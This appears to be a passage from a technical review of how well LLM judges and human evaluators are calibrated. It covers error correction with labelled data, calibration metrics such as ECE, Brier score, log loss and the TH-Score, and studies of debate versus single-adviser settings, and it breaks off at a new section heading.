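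Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, and the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. At all but a few levels, intervals around the raw approval rate almost never contained it.

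They also used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and 10% of the human votes used to measure its errors, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw verdicts put all six models in the right order in none of 100 trials, while the corrected estimates did so in 37. But with GPT-4.1, correction reduced the number of right orderings from 86 to 46, because the judge was already ranking well and the small labelled set added noise.

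If experts are available, they could label the new outputs directly. Labelling 400 outputs from the policy that is 80% correct would give a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 15 points if the 400 labels were used to measure the invented evaluator. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, when the policy is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues found a similar result with 56 pairings of judge and judged model. Only 6 reduced the number of human labels needed on MMLU-Pro, and none did on a harder benchmark with images, even before counting the cost of running the judge.

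Reusing old labels would reduce the number of new ones needed for correction, but this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for the new outputs. The base rate can change without biasing the estimate. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge's error rates were stable and fitted those of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five models. This reduced the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback from 17.6 points for the worst single judge to 1.2.

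The assumption that a judge has the same error rates on both models can also fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on MMLU-Pro biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

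Using a different method, PPI++, Fiedler correctly found that Gemma was ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. PPI++ starts from the human-labelled accuracy and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. Lee and colleagues found that the basic version of this method becomes biased when the labelled outputs have a different base rate from the new ones.

A verifier's error rates can also change as the model it judges improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose specificity fell from 68% to 17% as the model got stronger. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, and a correction based on the old rate would have counted many of the stronger model's wrong answers as correct.

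## Calibration curves and calibration scores

An auditor can check an evaluator's stated confidence at every level by drawing a calibration curve. The horizontal axis is stated confidence, and the vertical axis is how often outputs given that confidence are correct. A perfectly calibrated evaluator's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

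For the invented evaluator with the five-level scale, the curve follows the diagonal at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% confidence, because the share of correct outputs at each of these levels equals the stated confidence. The curve is flat between 70% and 90%, because only 70% of the 120 outputs rated 90% are correct. The last point is therefore 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

Weather forecasters made such comparisons long before anyone applied them to AI. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecast chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier added that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often each probability level is used. A calibration curve should therefore show the number of outputs beside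 each point.

### The scores

Several scores reduce the curve to a single number. The simplest is mean overconfidence:

mean overconfidence = average stated confidence − share correct

The invented evaluator's ratings average 0.56 and half the outputs are correct, so its mean overconfidence is 0.06. Expected calibration error (ECE) instead adds up the size of the gap at each level, whatever its direction:

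ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

Here *N* is the number of outputs, *n*ₖ is the number at level *k*, *c*ₖ is their stated confidence and *a*ₖ is the share of them that are correct. Confidence and accuracy differ only at the 90% level, so ECE is 120/400 × 0.20 = 0.06.

ECE and mean overconfidence agree here because there is only one gap between confidence and accuracy. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that ECE is never smaller than the size of mean overconfidence, but it can be much larger. Suppose an evaluator gives half the outputs a 90% chance of being correct and the other half 10%, and the shares actually correct are 70% and 30%. Its mean overconfidence is zero because the two 20-point gaps cancel, but its ECE is 0.20.

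The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)² over individual outputs, where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.

| Confidence | Outputs | Share correct | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 70% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| 70% | 80 | 70% | 0 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 60 | 50% | 0 | 15.0 |
| 30% | 80 | 30% | 0 | 16.8 |
| 10% | 60 | 10% | 0 | 5.4 |
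| Total | 400 | 50% | 0.06 | 84.0 |

Dividing 84 by 400 gives a Brier score of 0.21. An evaluator that answered 50% every time would score 0.25 on this set, so 0.21 is a modest improvement on knowing nothing. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. Some papers still use it.)

Log loss is the average of −ln(*c*) for correct outputs and −ln(1 − *c*) for wrong ones. The invented evaluator scores 0.63, compared with 0.69 for answering 50% every time. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, and it becomes infinite if an evaluator is certain and wrong about even one output. Changing the invented evaluator's rating of one of its 36 wrong outputs from 90% to 100% would be enough to cause this, but would raise its Brier score by less than 0.001.

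Researchers avoid an infinite log loss by moving ratings of 0% and 100% slightly inwards, but the score then depends on how far they move them. Afrin and Shihab use a limit of one in a million, which would give the invented evaluator a log loss of 0.66 after that single claim of certainty. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ it would be 0.71, worse than answering 50% every time. Tian and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4's confidence by asking the model for it and, separately, by counting how many of ten repeated answers agreed, with unanimous agreement counted as 100%. Its log loss was 0.69 with the first method and 6.12 with the second, while its Brier score rose only from 0.24 to 0.34.

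### Why honest ratings score best

Suppose an evaluator believes that an output has probability *q* of being correct, but reports *r*. With probability *q* the output is correct and the squared error is (1 − *r*)². Otherwise the squared error is *r*². The expected Brier score is:

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (*r* − *q*)² is zero only when *r* equals *q*, so any other report makes the expected score worse.

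A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. (They treat scores as rewards to maximise. Most recent work treats them as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and the formulas here do too.)

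Some natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, an evaluator that believed 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it said so and only 0.30 if it claimed 100%. ECE isn't proper either, since an evaluator can get a perfect score of zero by reporting the base rate every time, whatever it believes. This matters when evaluators have something to gain from their scores. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Each participant's chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score, so exaggerating would have cost them money on average. But a proper score only rewards evaluators for reporting what they believe, and an honest evaluator can still be overconfident.

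### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms that measure the evaluator's calibration, its discrimination, and the difficulty of the set. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives these terms by comparing three sets of ratings.

The first set is the evaluator's own ratings, which score 0.210. The second replaces each rating with the share actually correct at that level. For the invented evaluator this only changes 90% to 70%, and the score improves to 0.198. The third gives every output the base rate of 50% and scores 0.250. The calibration term is the improvement from correcting the ratings, 0.210 − 0.198 = 0.012. The discrimination term is how far the corrected ratings beat the base rate, 0.250 − 0.198 = 0.052. So:

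Brier score = calibration term − discrimination term + base-rate term = 0.012 − 0.052 + 0.250 = 0.210

The same terms come directly from the curve. If *ā* is the base rate, the calibration term is the weighted average of (*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)², the discrimination term is the weighted average of (*a*ₖ − *ā*)², and the base-rate term is *ā*(1 − *ā*). Statisticians call them reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which is confusing because high "reliability" means poor calibration.

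Fully correcting the hypothetical evaluator's overconfidence would improve its Brier score by only 0.012. That seems very little, given that 30% of the verdicts it is most confident in are wrong. Most of the gap between its score and a perfect one comes from weak discrimination, which relabelling its ratings cannot fix.

The base-rate term makes Brier scores hard to compare between audit sets. On a set where 95% of outputs are correct, an evaluator that gives 95% confidence every time scores 0.0475, so a score of 0.05 there would be worse than always giving the base rate. By the test in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful if it scores below its base-rate term, which means that its discrimination term is larger than its calibration term. Some researchers report a skill score, the proportional improvement on the base-rate forecast. For example, a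 score of 0.21 with a base-rate term of 0.25 gives a skill score of 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 16%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, which means that misreporting confidence can improve the expected score, although Murphy showed that this gain becomes negligible with many forecasts.

Reporting the calibration and discrimination terms separately can show what has changed. In the blood-cell experiment, participants who practised alongside an AI model that displayed unusually cautious probabilities mostly learned to give less extreme probabilities themselves, not to recognise blasts better. When they later worked alone, their calibration term had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041, a clearly larger improvement than in the other groups. Their discrimination term had risen by 0.010, but this was not clearly different from the changes in the other groups.

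### Why one score is not enough

An evaluator that always reports the base rate has an ECE of zero but no discrimination. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and log loss as their main measures of LLM judges, and ECE only as a secondary one.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, because any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence leaves it unchanged. Suppose the invented evaluator's five ratings became 92%, 94%, 96%, 98% and 99%, in the same order as before. Its AUROC would still be 0.74, but its ECE would rise from 0.06 to 0.46, and the evaluator would accept every wrong output with at least 92% confidence.

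ECE also doesn't show where the errors are. The evaluator with the four-level scale has an ECE of 0.06 too, but its largest gaps are 10 points, at 90% and 10%, instead of one gap of 20 points at 90%.

Even several scores together can miss a difference that matters in practice. Here are two more invented evaluators, each judging 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs.

| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
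|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 80 outputs at 90%, 320 at 40% | 80 outputs at 10%, 320 at 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 64% |

Both are perfectly calibrated. The strict evaluator is better for a team that wants outputs it can use without checking, because it finds 80 that are 90% likely to be correct. The lenient evaluator finds none that likely to be correct, but it is better for throwing out obvious failures. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* likewise notes that two sets of judgements with the same discrimination term can support opposite decisions.

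### Bins

The invented evaluators use only a few confidence levels, but a model may report 83.1% confidence for one output and 84.7% for the next. An auditor then has to group the ratings into ranges, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its ratings that are correct. The choice of bins affects the result, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. For the evaluator with the four-level scale, merging the levels into one bin above 50% and one below lowers ECE from 0.06 to 0.04.

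Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the calibration error and can hide nearly all of it. They also tested an image classifier that had already been recalibrated. With the usual 15 bins, its measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the actual error was at least twice that. Siegert explains that when a bin mixes different ratings, the three terms of Murphy's decomposition add up to the Brier score of the bin averages, which usually differs from the score of the original ratings.

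The most common method divides the confidence scale into equal ranges, or bins. An overconfident evaluator puts most of its ratings in the top bin, which leaves very few outputs in the others. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with known calibration error and found that bins with equal numbers of outputs gave more accurate estimates. They also proposed choosing the number of bins by adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

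Another option is to fit a smooth curve instead of using bins. The blood-cell study assumes that the log-odds of the true frequency equal *α* times the log-odds of the rating, plus *β*. An *α* below 1 means that ratings are too extreme. In the group that improved, *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55. With *β* set to 0, a rating of 90% corresponded to a true frequency of about 65% before and 77% after. Fitting two parameters takes much less data than estimating 15 bins, but this kind of curve couldn't reproduce the invented evaluator's curve, which is exact up to 70% and then flat.

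### What a small audit can support

In a small sample, chance creates gaps even when the evaluator is perfectly calibrated, and ECE counts every gap as an error. A perfectly calibrated evaluator who used the five levels as often as the invented evaluator does would still have an average ECE of about 0.035 in an audit of 400 outputs, and about 0.07 in an audit of 100. The smaller audit would make this evaluator look worse than the invented one. Roelofs and colleagues found that this bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models.

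Debiased estimates subtract the error expected from chance. For squared calibration error, the calibration term of the Brier score, Kumar and colleagues use a correction from meteorology that subtracts *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1) from the squared gap at each level. This lowers the invented evaluator's figure from 0.012 to 0.0095. They prove that the number of outputs needed is proportional to the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate, but to the square root of the number of bins for the debiased one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often, and that debiased estimates can be slightly negative.

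Ordinary ECE needs a different correction, which Kumar and colleagues also proposed. As *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes it, the auditor redraws the share correct in each bin from a normal distribution around the observed value, measures how much ECE grows on average, and subtracts that growth. Here this roughly halves the ECE, from 0.06 to 0.03. It overcorrects because the invented table matches its ratings exactly at four levels, which a real sample would almost never do.

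A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might vary. The auditor draws 400 outputs at random from the audit set, with repeats allowed, recomputes the score, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. If the set has several outputs for each problem, the auditor should draw whole problems. This works well for the Brier score, where the 95% interval is about 0.185 to 0.235, below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. Uncorrected ECE is less suitable because resampling adds more chance gaps between confidence and accuracy. The resampled ECEs would average about 0.09, and most would be above the 0.06 that the auditor measured. For squared calibration error, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval from a debiased estimate.

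Roelofs and colleagues calculated that an audit of fewer than 500 outputs can reliably detect a calibration error only if it is above 10 percentage points, and that detecting an error of 2 points takes more than 10,000 outputs. They measured error as the square root of the average squared gap. The invented evaluator's error is 11 points by this measure, so an audit of 400 outputs would be near the limit of what their general-purpose test can detect.

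But an auditor who decided beforehand to check the 90% level can learn much more from the same audit. The 95% interval for the share correct at that level is about 61% to 77%, well below 90%. Confirming good calibration from this audit is much harder. Exactly half of the 60 outputs rated 50% are correct, but the interval there runs from 38% to 62%. When about 80% of outputs at a level are correct, measuring that share to within 5 points takes around 250 outputs at that level. So a small audit can catch a large error at a level chosen in advance, but it can't rank two evaluators with ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06.

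### The TH-Score

Tian and colleagues object that ECE gives no special attention to the confidence levels that drive decisions, and that the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. Their alternative, the TH-Score, uses only judgements with confidence near the top or bottom of the scale, by default within 10 points of 100% or 0%:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage

Percentage is the share of all judgements that fall in the two extreme ranges, and accuracy is the share of those judgements that are right. A judge scores well if it uses these ranges often and is often right when it does. Both measures are useful because a judge that is 95% accurate when confident, but almost never confident, saves little work.

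However, the formula never compares accuracy with stated confidence, so it doesn't measure calibration. If ratings of exactly 90% and 10% are counted, the invented evaluator has 180 judgements in the two ranges and is right on 138 of them, which gives a TH-Score of 13.8. If it corrected its overconfidence by changing every 90% to 70%, its ECE would fall to zero and its Brier score would improve, but its TH-Score would drop to 7.4. If it instead changed every 70% to 90% and every 30% to 10%, its ECE would more than double to 0.14 but its TH-Score would rise to 22.5, so a judge optimized for TH-Score would learn to overstate its confidence.

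The formula also rewards a judge for making many accurate picks in the bottom confidence range, even though Tian and colleagues suggest discarding picks with very low confidence when a judge chooses the better of two answers. A judge that is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 5% sure would score well despite being badly calibrated.

The score also depends on the chosen range. With a range of 5 points, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini score zero because they never gave such extreme ratings. Tian and colleagues recommend a value at which most models have plenty of data, which means choosing it after seeing the results. The published figures also don't fit the formula. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, 68.57% of judgements were in range and 90.75% of those were correct, which should give a score of 34.5, but the paper reports 17.52. Another table in the paper lists that same score for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

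A proper score can also give more weight to particular decisions. Suppose a user accepts an output when its rating reaches a threshold *t*, loses *t* by accepting a wrong output, and loses 1 − *t* by rejecting a correct one. Averaging this loss over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives half the Brier score, so the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery set out the general result, which allows a team to put most of the weight near its own threshold and still have a proper score.

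When all the weight is on the 90% threshold, accepting a wrong output counts nine times as much as rejecting a correct one. The invented evaluator accepts 36 wrong outputs at that threshold and rejects 116 correct ones, for a total loss of 36 × 0.9 + 116 × 0.1 = 44. Rejecting all 400 outputs would give a loss of 20. A team that weighs errors this way would do better to ignore the evaluator's 90% ratings, even though its Brier score is better than that of a constant 50% rating.

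## How well calibrated human evaluators are

A person's measured calibration depends partly on how researchers ask for confidence. Some ask for the probability that an output is correct, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Others ask for a verdict and then for confidence in that verdict. If only two verdicts are possible, this confidence should never fall below 50%.

People don't always use a confidence scale to express probabilities. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19 true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The published rates imply that about half of the verdicts rated 40 or less were right, so the participants who gave those ratings probably meant "I'm guessing" and not "I'm probably wrong". Treating such ratings as probabilities in a Brier score therefore penalises these participants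 for a belief they probably didn't hold.

The scale also limits what people can report. If it goes up in steps of 25 points, someone who is 90% sure has to choose between 75% and 100%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from 5% to 95%. Nobody can claim certainty, which limits how much a confident error can count against an evaluator, but an evaluator who is always right will look slightly underconfident.

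A confidence rating taken before an evaluator sees advice shows how confident they already were, and a second rating afterward shows how much the advice changed that. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) treats confidence before and after advice as separate subjects, since initial confidence may affect whether people seek advice at all.

Asking people how confident they are may change how they answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which people answered hard questions about films and could decline to answer. Without AI advice or payment for accuracy, participants declined 36% and 44% of questions in the first two experiments, but only 17% in the third, where they rated their confidence after every answer. The last two experiments dropped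 the rating, and participants declined 32% and 35%. The paper suggests that the rating may have encouraged guessing, but different people took part in each experiment, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Paying for accuracy had modest effects. In the third experiment, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Without AI advice, the paid participants averaged 38% confidence and answered 33% of the questions correctly, but they declined only 21%, so on average they lost money by guessing. Payment raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points and confidence by 8, so it did not narrow the gap between them. In the fourth experiment, which reminded participants of the rule before every question, payment raised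 the share of questions they declined from 32% to 41%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) scored participants' confidence ratings with a version of log loss, a proper scoring rule that rewards honest ratings. The screen showed what score a rating would earn if the preferred answer was right or wrong, and a leaderboard ranked participants. They were paid by the hour regardless of score, so their scores affected only their rank.

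### The hard-easy effect

People's overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, found that people were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

An evaluator can show this effect without changing how it rates outputs. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator with the five-level scale judges three batches of outputs, and in each batch rates correct and wrong outputs exactly as before.

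| Outputs that are correct | Average rating | Overconfidence | Correct among outputs rated 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | +25 points | 44% |
| 50% | 56% | +6 points | 70% |
| 75% | 62% | −13 points | 88% |

The evaluator separates correct outputs from wrong ones equally well in every batch. It looks overconfident on the first batch and underconfident on the last because its ratings change less between batches than the share of correct outputs does. A finding that people are overconfident by 25 points therefore depends on the study's questions as well as its participants.

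In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued that much of the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, comes from how it is measured. For example, a person who reports 100% confidence can err only by being overconfident. When Juslin and his colleagues controlled for such problems in data from earlier studies, the effect almost disappeared.

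People who are only slightly overconfident on average can also be much more overconfident when they feel certain. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people recruited online to answer ten yes-or-no reasoning questions each. Their average confidence was 70% and they got 66% right, an overconfidence of only 4 points. But when they said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, and when they said 50%, they were right 54% of the time.

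### Judging a model from its explanation

Sun and colleagues' participants rated their own answers. Steyvers and colleagues (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) asked people to rate a model's answers, which is closer to what an evaluator does. Each of the 301 participants rated 40 answers based on what the model had written. They were not supposed to look anything up for the trivia questions, and their pay didn't depend on accuracy.

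The models are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which the participants never saw. They then chose questions so that participants would see answers from across the whole range of model confidence.

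In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default.

| Model | ECE, model's own confidence | ECE, people | AUROC, model's own confidence | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was at least about twice the model's, mostly because they were overconfident. On trivia, people and the model had similar calibration error, although the model's was almost all underconfidence. People's discrimination was poor in all three cases, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

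The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would in ordinary use. The small GPT-4o answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those chosen for the experiment. Someone who knew the model's usual accuracy would have rated it too highly here. But the selection can't explain all of the overconfidence, because it barely changed PaLM 2's accuracy (51% before and 50% after), and people's ECE was highest for that model.

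The ECE for people also pools everyone's ratings, so one person's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence. The average individual could therefore be worse calibrated than the table suggests.

### Length and wording

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest type gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about 9 words.

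Longer explanations made the 179 participants more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Evaluators who see longer explanations may therefore accept more wrong answers.

Participants responded to the wording, so a model might improve their calibration by saying when it is unsure. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, people's ECE fell to 0.150 and their AUROC rose to 0.694. However, the researchers chose the boundaries between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get good results on these same ratings. Averaged over all the boundaries they tried, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649, which is still an improvement but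 a smaller one.

Better calibration didn't give people the knowledge to correct the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### One adviser or two debaters

An evaluator who can't check an answer might do better by hearing someone argue against it. In a debate, two speakers defend different answers and a person, whom these studies call the judge, decides between them. The usual comparison is with a single adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. (The papers call this adviser a "consultant".)

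Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories. The speakers could read the story and quote from it, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. Nineteen people took part, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team. GPT-4 replaced the human speakers in some sessions, but the judges were always human.

| Setting | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | ECE of final ratings |
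|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Judges were overconfident at 90–100% confidence in every setting. Even in the human debates, they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident with a human adviser. Human advisers defending the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time.

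Judges with a human adviser were so confident when they were wrong that their scores lost the benefit of their accuracy. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 each time the judge asked for another round. Answering 50% immediately would score −1. These judges averaged −1.24 over about four rounds, or about −1 without the penalty for extra rounds. If they had picked the same answers but reported 74% confidence every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty.

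The lower ECE in human debates is weaker evidence than the difference in accuracy. Chance inflates ECE in samples this small, especially in the three smaller groups. According to the paper, the data for the four settings also weren't collected at the same time or with the same mix of participants.

Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger AI speakers, and their judges were underconfident in debates. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% with a single adviser, and their Brier scores were also better in debates. Judges who only read the debate transcript were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions and were right on 94% of those. This implies they were right on about 77% of the rest, where their confidence was below 75%.

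Several differences could explain why these judges were underconfident while Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. These judges couldn't report more than 95% confidence. The researchers also trained 30 paid annotators and kept only the 21 who agreed best with the others and gave the best explanations. The result may show that selected and practised evaluators can avoid overconfidence, but it doesn't show how well calibrated an ordinary person would be.

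In both studies, the judges had no opinion about the stories beforehand. Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 because people often already had opinions about them, and recruited equal numbers of participants with mainstream and sceptical views. Participants judged each claim before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
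|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Participants initially scored slightly worse than 0.25, the score for a constant rating of 50%. They scored slightly better than 0.25 after a debate and much worse after hearing from one adviser. Accuracy barely changed with the adviser, so the worse score came mostly from misplaced confidence.

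They were more likely to change their verdict when the adviser was right, but the adviser still talked them out of many correct verdicts. When they began with the wrong verdict and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds, compared with 51% when they began with the right verdict and the adviser argued for the wrong one.

The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the researchers picked the 51 debate participants from the 68 people who had taken part in the adviser sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 had also already practised the task. The two groups' initial accuracy and Brier scores were almost the same, so the debate group didn't start with better judgement of the claims. But thoughtful participants might learn more from any exchange of arguments, which could explain some of the improvement.

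An adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time is unusually bad, and Michael and colleagues describe theirs as a worst case. If most advice were correct, evaluators who believed it just as readily would have better Brier scores.

### Advice chosen to be wrong

Ordinary advice from a model can make people more accurate but also more overconfident. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing one from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 points, but confidence rose more, which added 4.2 points to overconfidence. Also showing the model's confidence added 7.6 points to overconfidence without significantly improving accuracy. The effect came from people who had been unsure of their first answer, while those who had been more confident hardly changed.

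*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web in July, reported that with AI advice, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from more than one group of participants in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The "I don't know" figures are from an experiment with 310 participants, the accuracy figures combine the unpaid participants from three others, and the confidence figures are from the only experiment that asked for confidence.

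The researchers deliberately chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong. They asked about small visual details, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, because people rarely write about these online. The model almost always answered incorrectly. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest question. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that people follow wrong advice, but it doesn't measure how often AI advice is wrong.

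This design can show whether people rely on advice too much, because the advice was not usually right. If it had been, following it would have been sensible. Participants gave up some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the confidence experiment, unpaid participants averaged 30% confidence and 28% accuracy without advice, and 76% confidence and 10% accuracy with it.

But the 66-point gap doesn't measure calibration in everyday use. Participants didn't know that the assistant had been set up to fail, and 76% confidence would be about right for one that is correct three-quarters of the time. The experiment is closer to a measure of the false-positive rate, because it shows how people respond when the output is wrong. The paper doesn't show whether advice that was usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

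Payment also helped a little here. Participants who stood to lose money asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those who did not. Their accuracy was higher, at 17% rather than 10%, but their confidence stayed at about 74%. In the final experiment, the advice appeared whether participants wanted it or not, and unpaid participants answered "I don't know" to only 1% of questions.

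### Users, evaluators and experts

The people in the film experiments were users looking for an answer, and nobody asked them to judge whether the AI was right. Evaluators asked to do so might be more suspicious. Sun and colleagues' participants were also answering questions for themselves. Steyvers and colleagues' participants were evaluators in the sense used here, as were the judges in the debate studies, although the judges were choosing between two answers or deciding on a claim.

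Most of these evaluators could read an explanation or question a speaker, but had no good way to check the output. They couldn't open the story, or run tests as Wen and colleagues' programming students could. The results therefore apply best to people who must judge an answer by how convincing it sounds, and may overstate the errors of evaluators with time, tools and access to the evidence.

None of these studies tested specialists on outputs from their own field. Steyvers and colleagues came closest by comparing participants who expected to score above 50% on a topic with those who expected less. For GPT-3.5's answers, the two groups' ECEs were 0.289 and 0.292, and their AUROCs did not clearly differ. But people who think they know a subject aren't necessarily experts in it, and the participants were members of the public answering questions that went up to professional level.

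Evaluators differ in skill. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the two best judges made no mistakes in a combined 36 sessions, and every judge in the top half was at least 90% accurate. Some of that is luck, since some judges would score higher than others by chance even if all were equally skilled. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Specialists should be less overconfident on outputs that are easy for them to check, and the hard-easy effect suggests that they may even be underconfident. The same effect would make them overconfident on outputs at the limit of their knowledge. In TheoPhysEval, for example, physicists found errors in some of their own solutions only after a model disagreed with them.

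## How well calibrated model evaluators are

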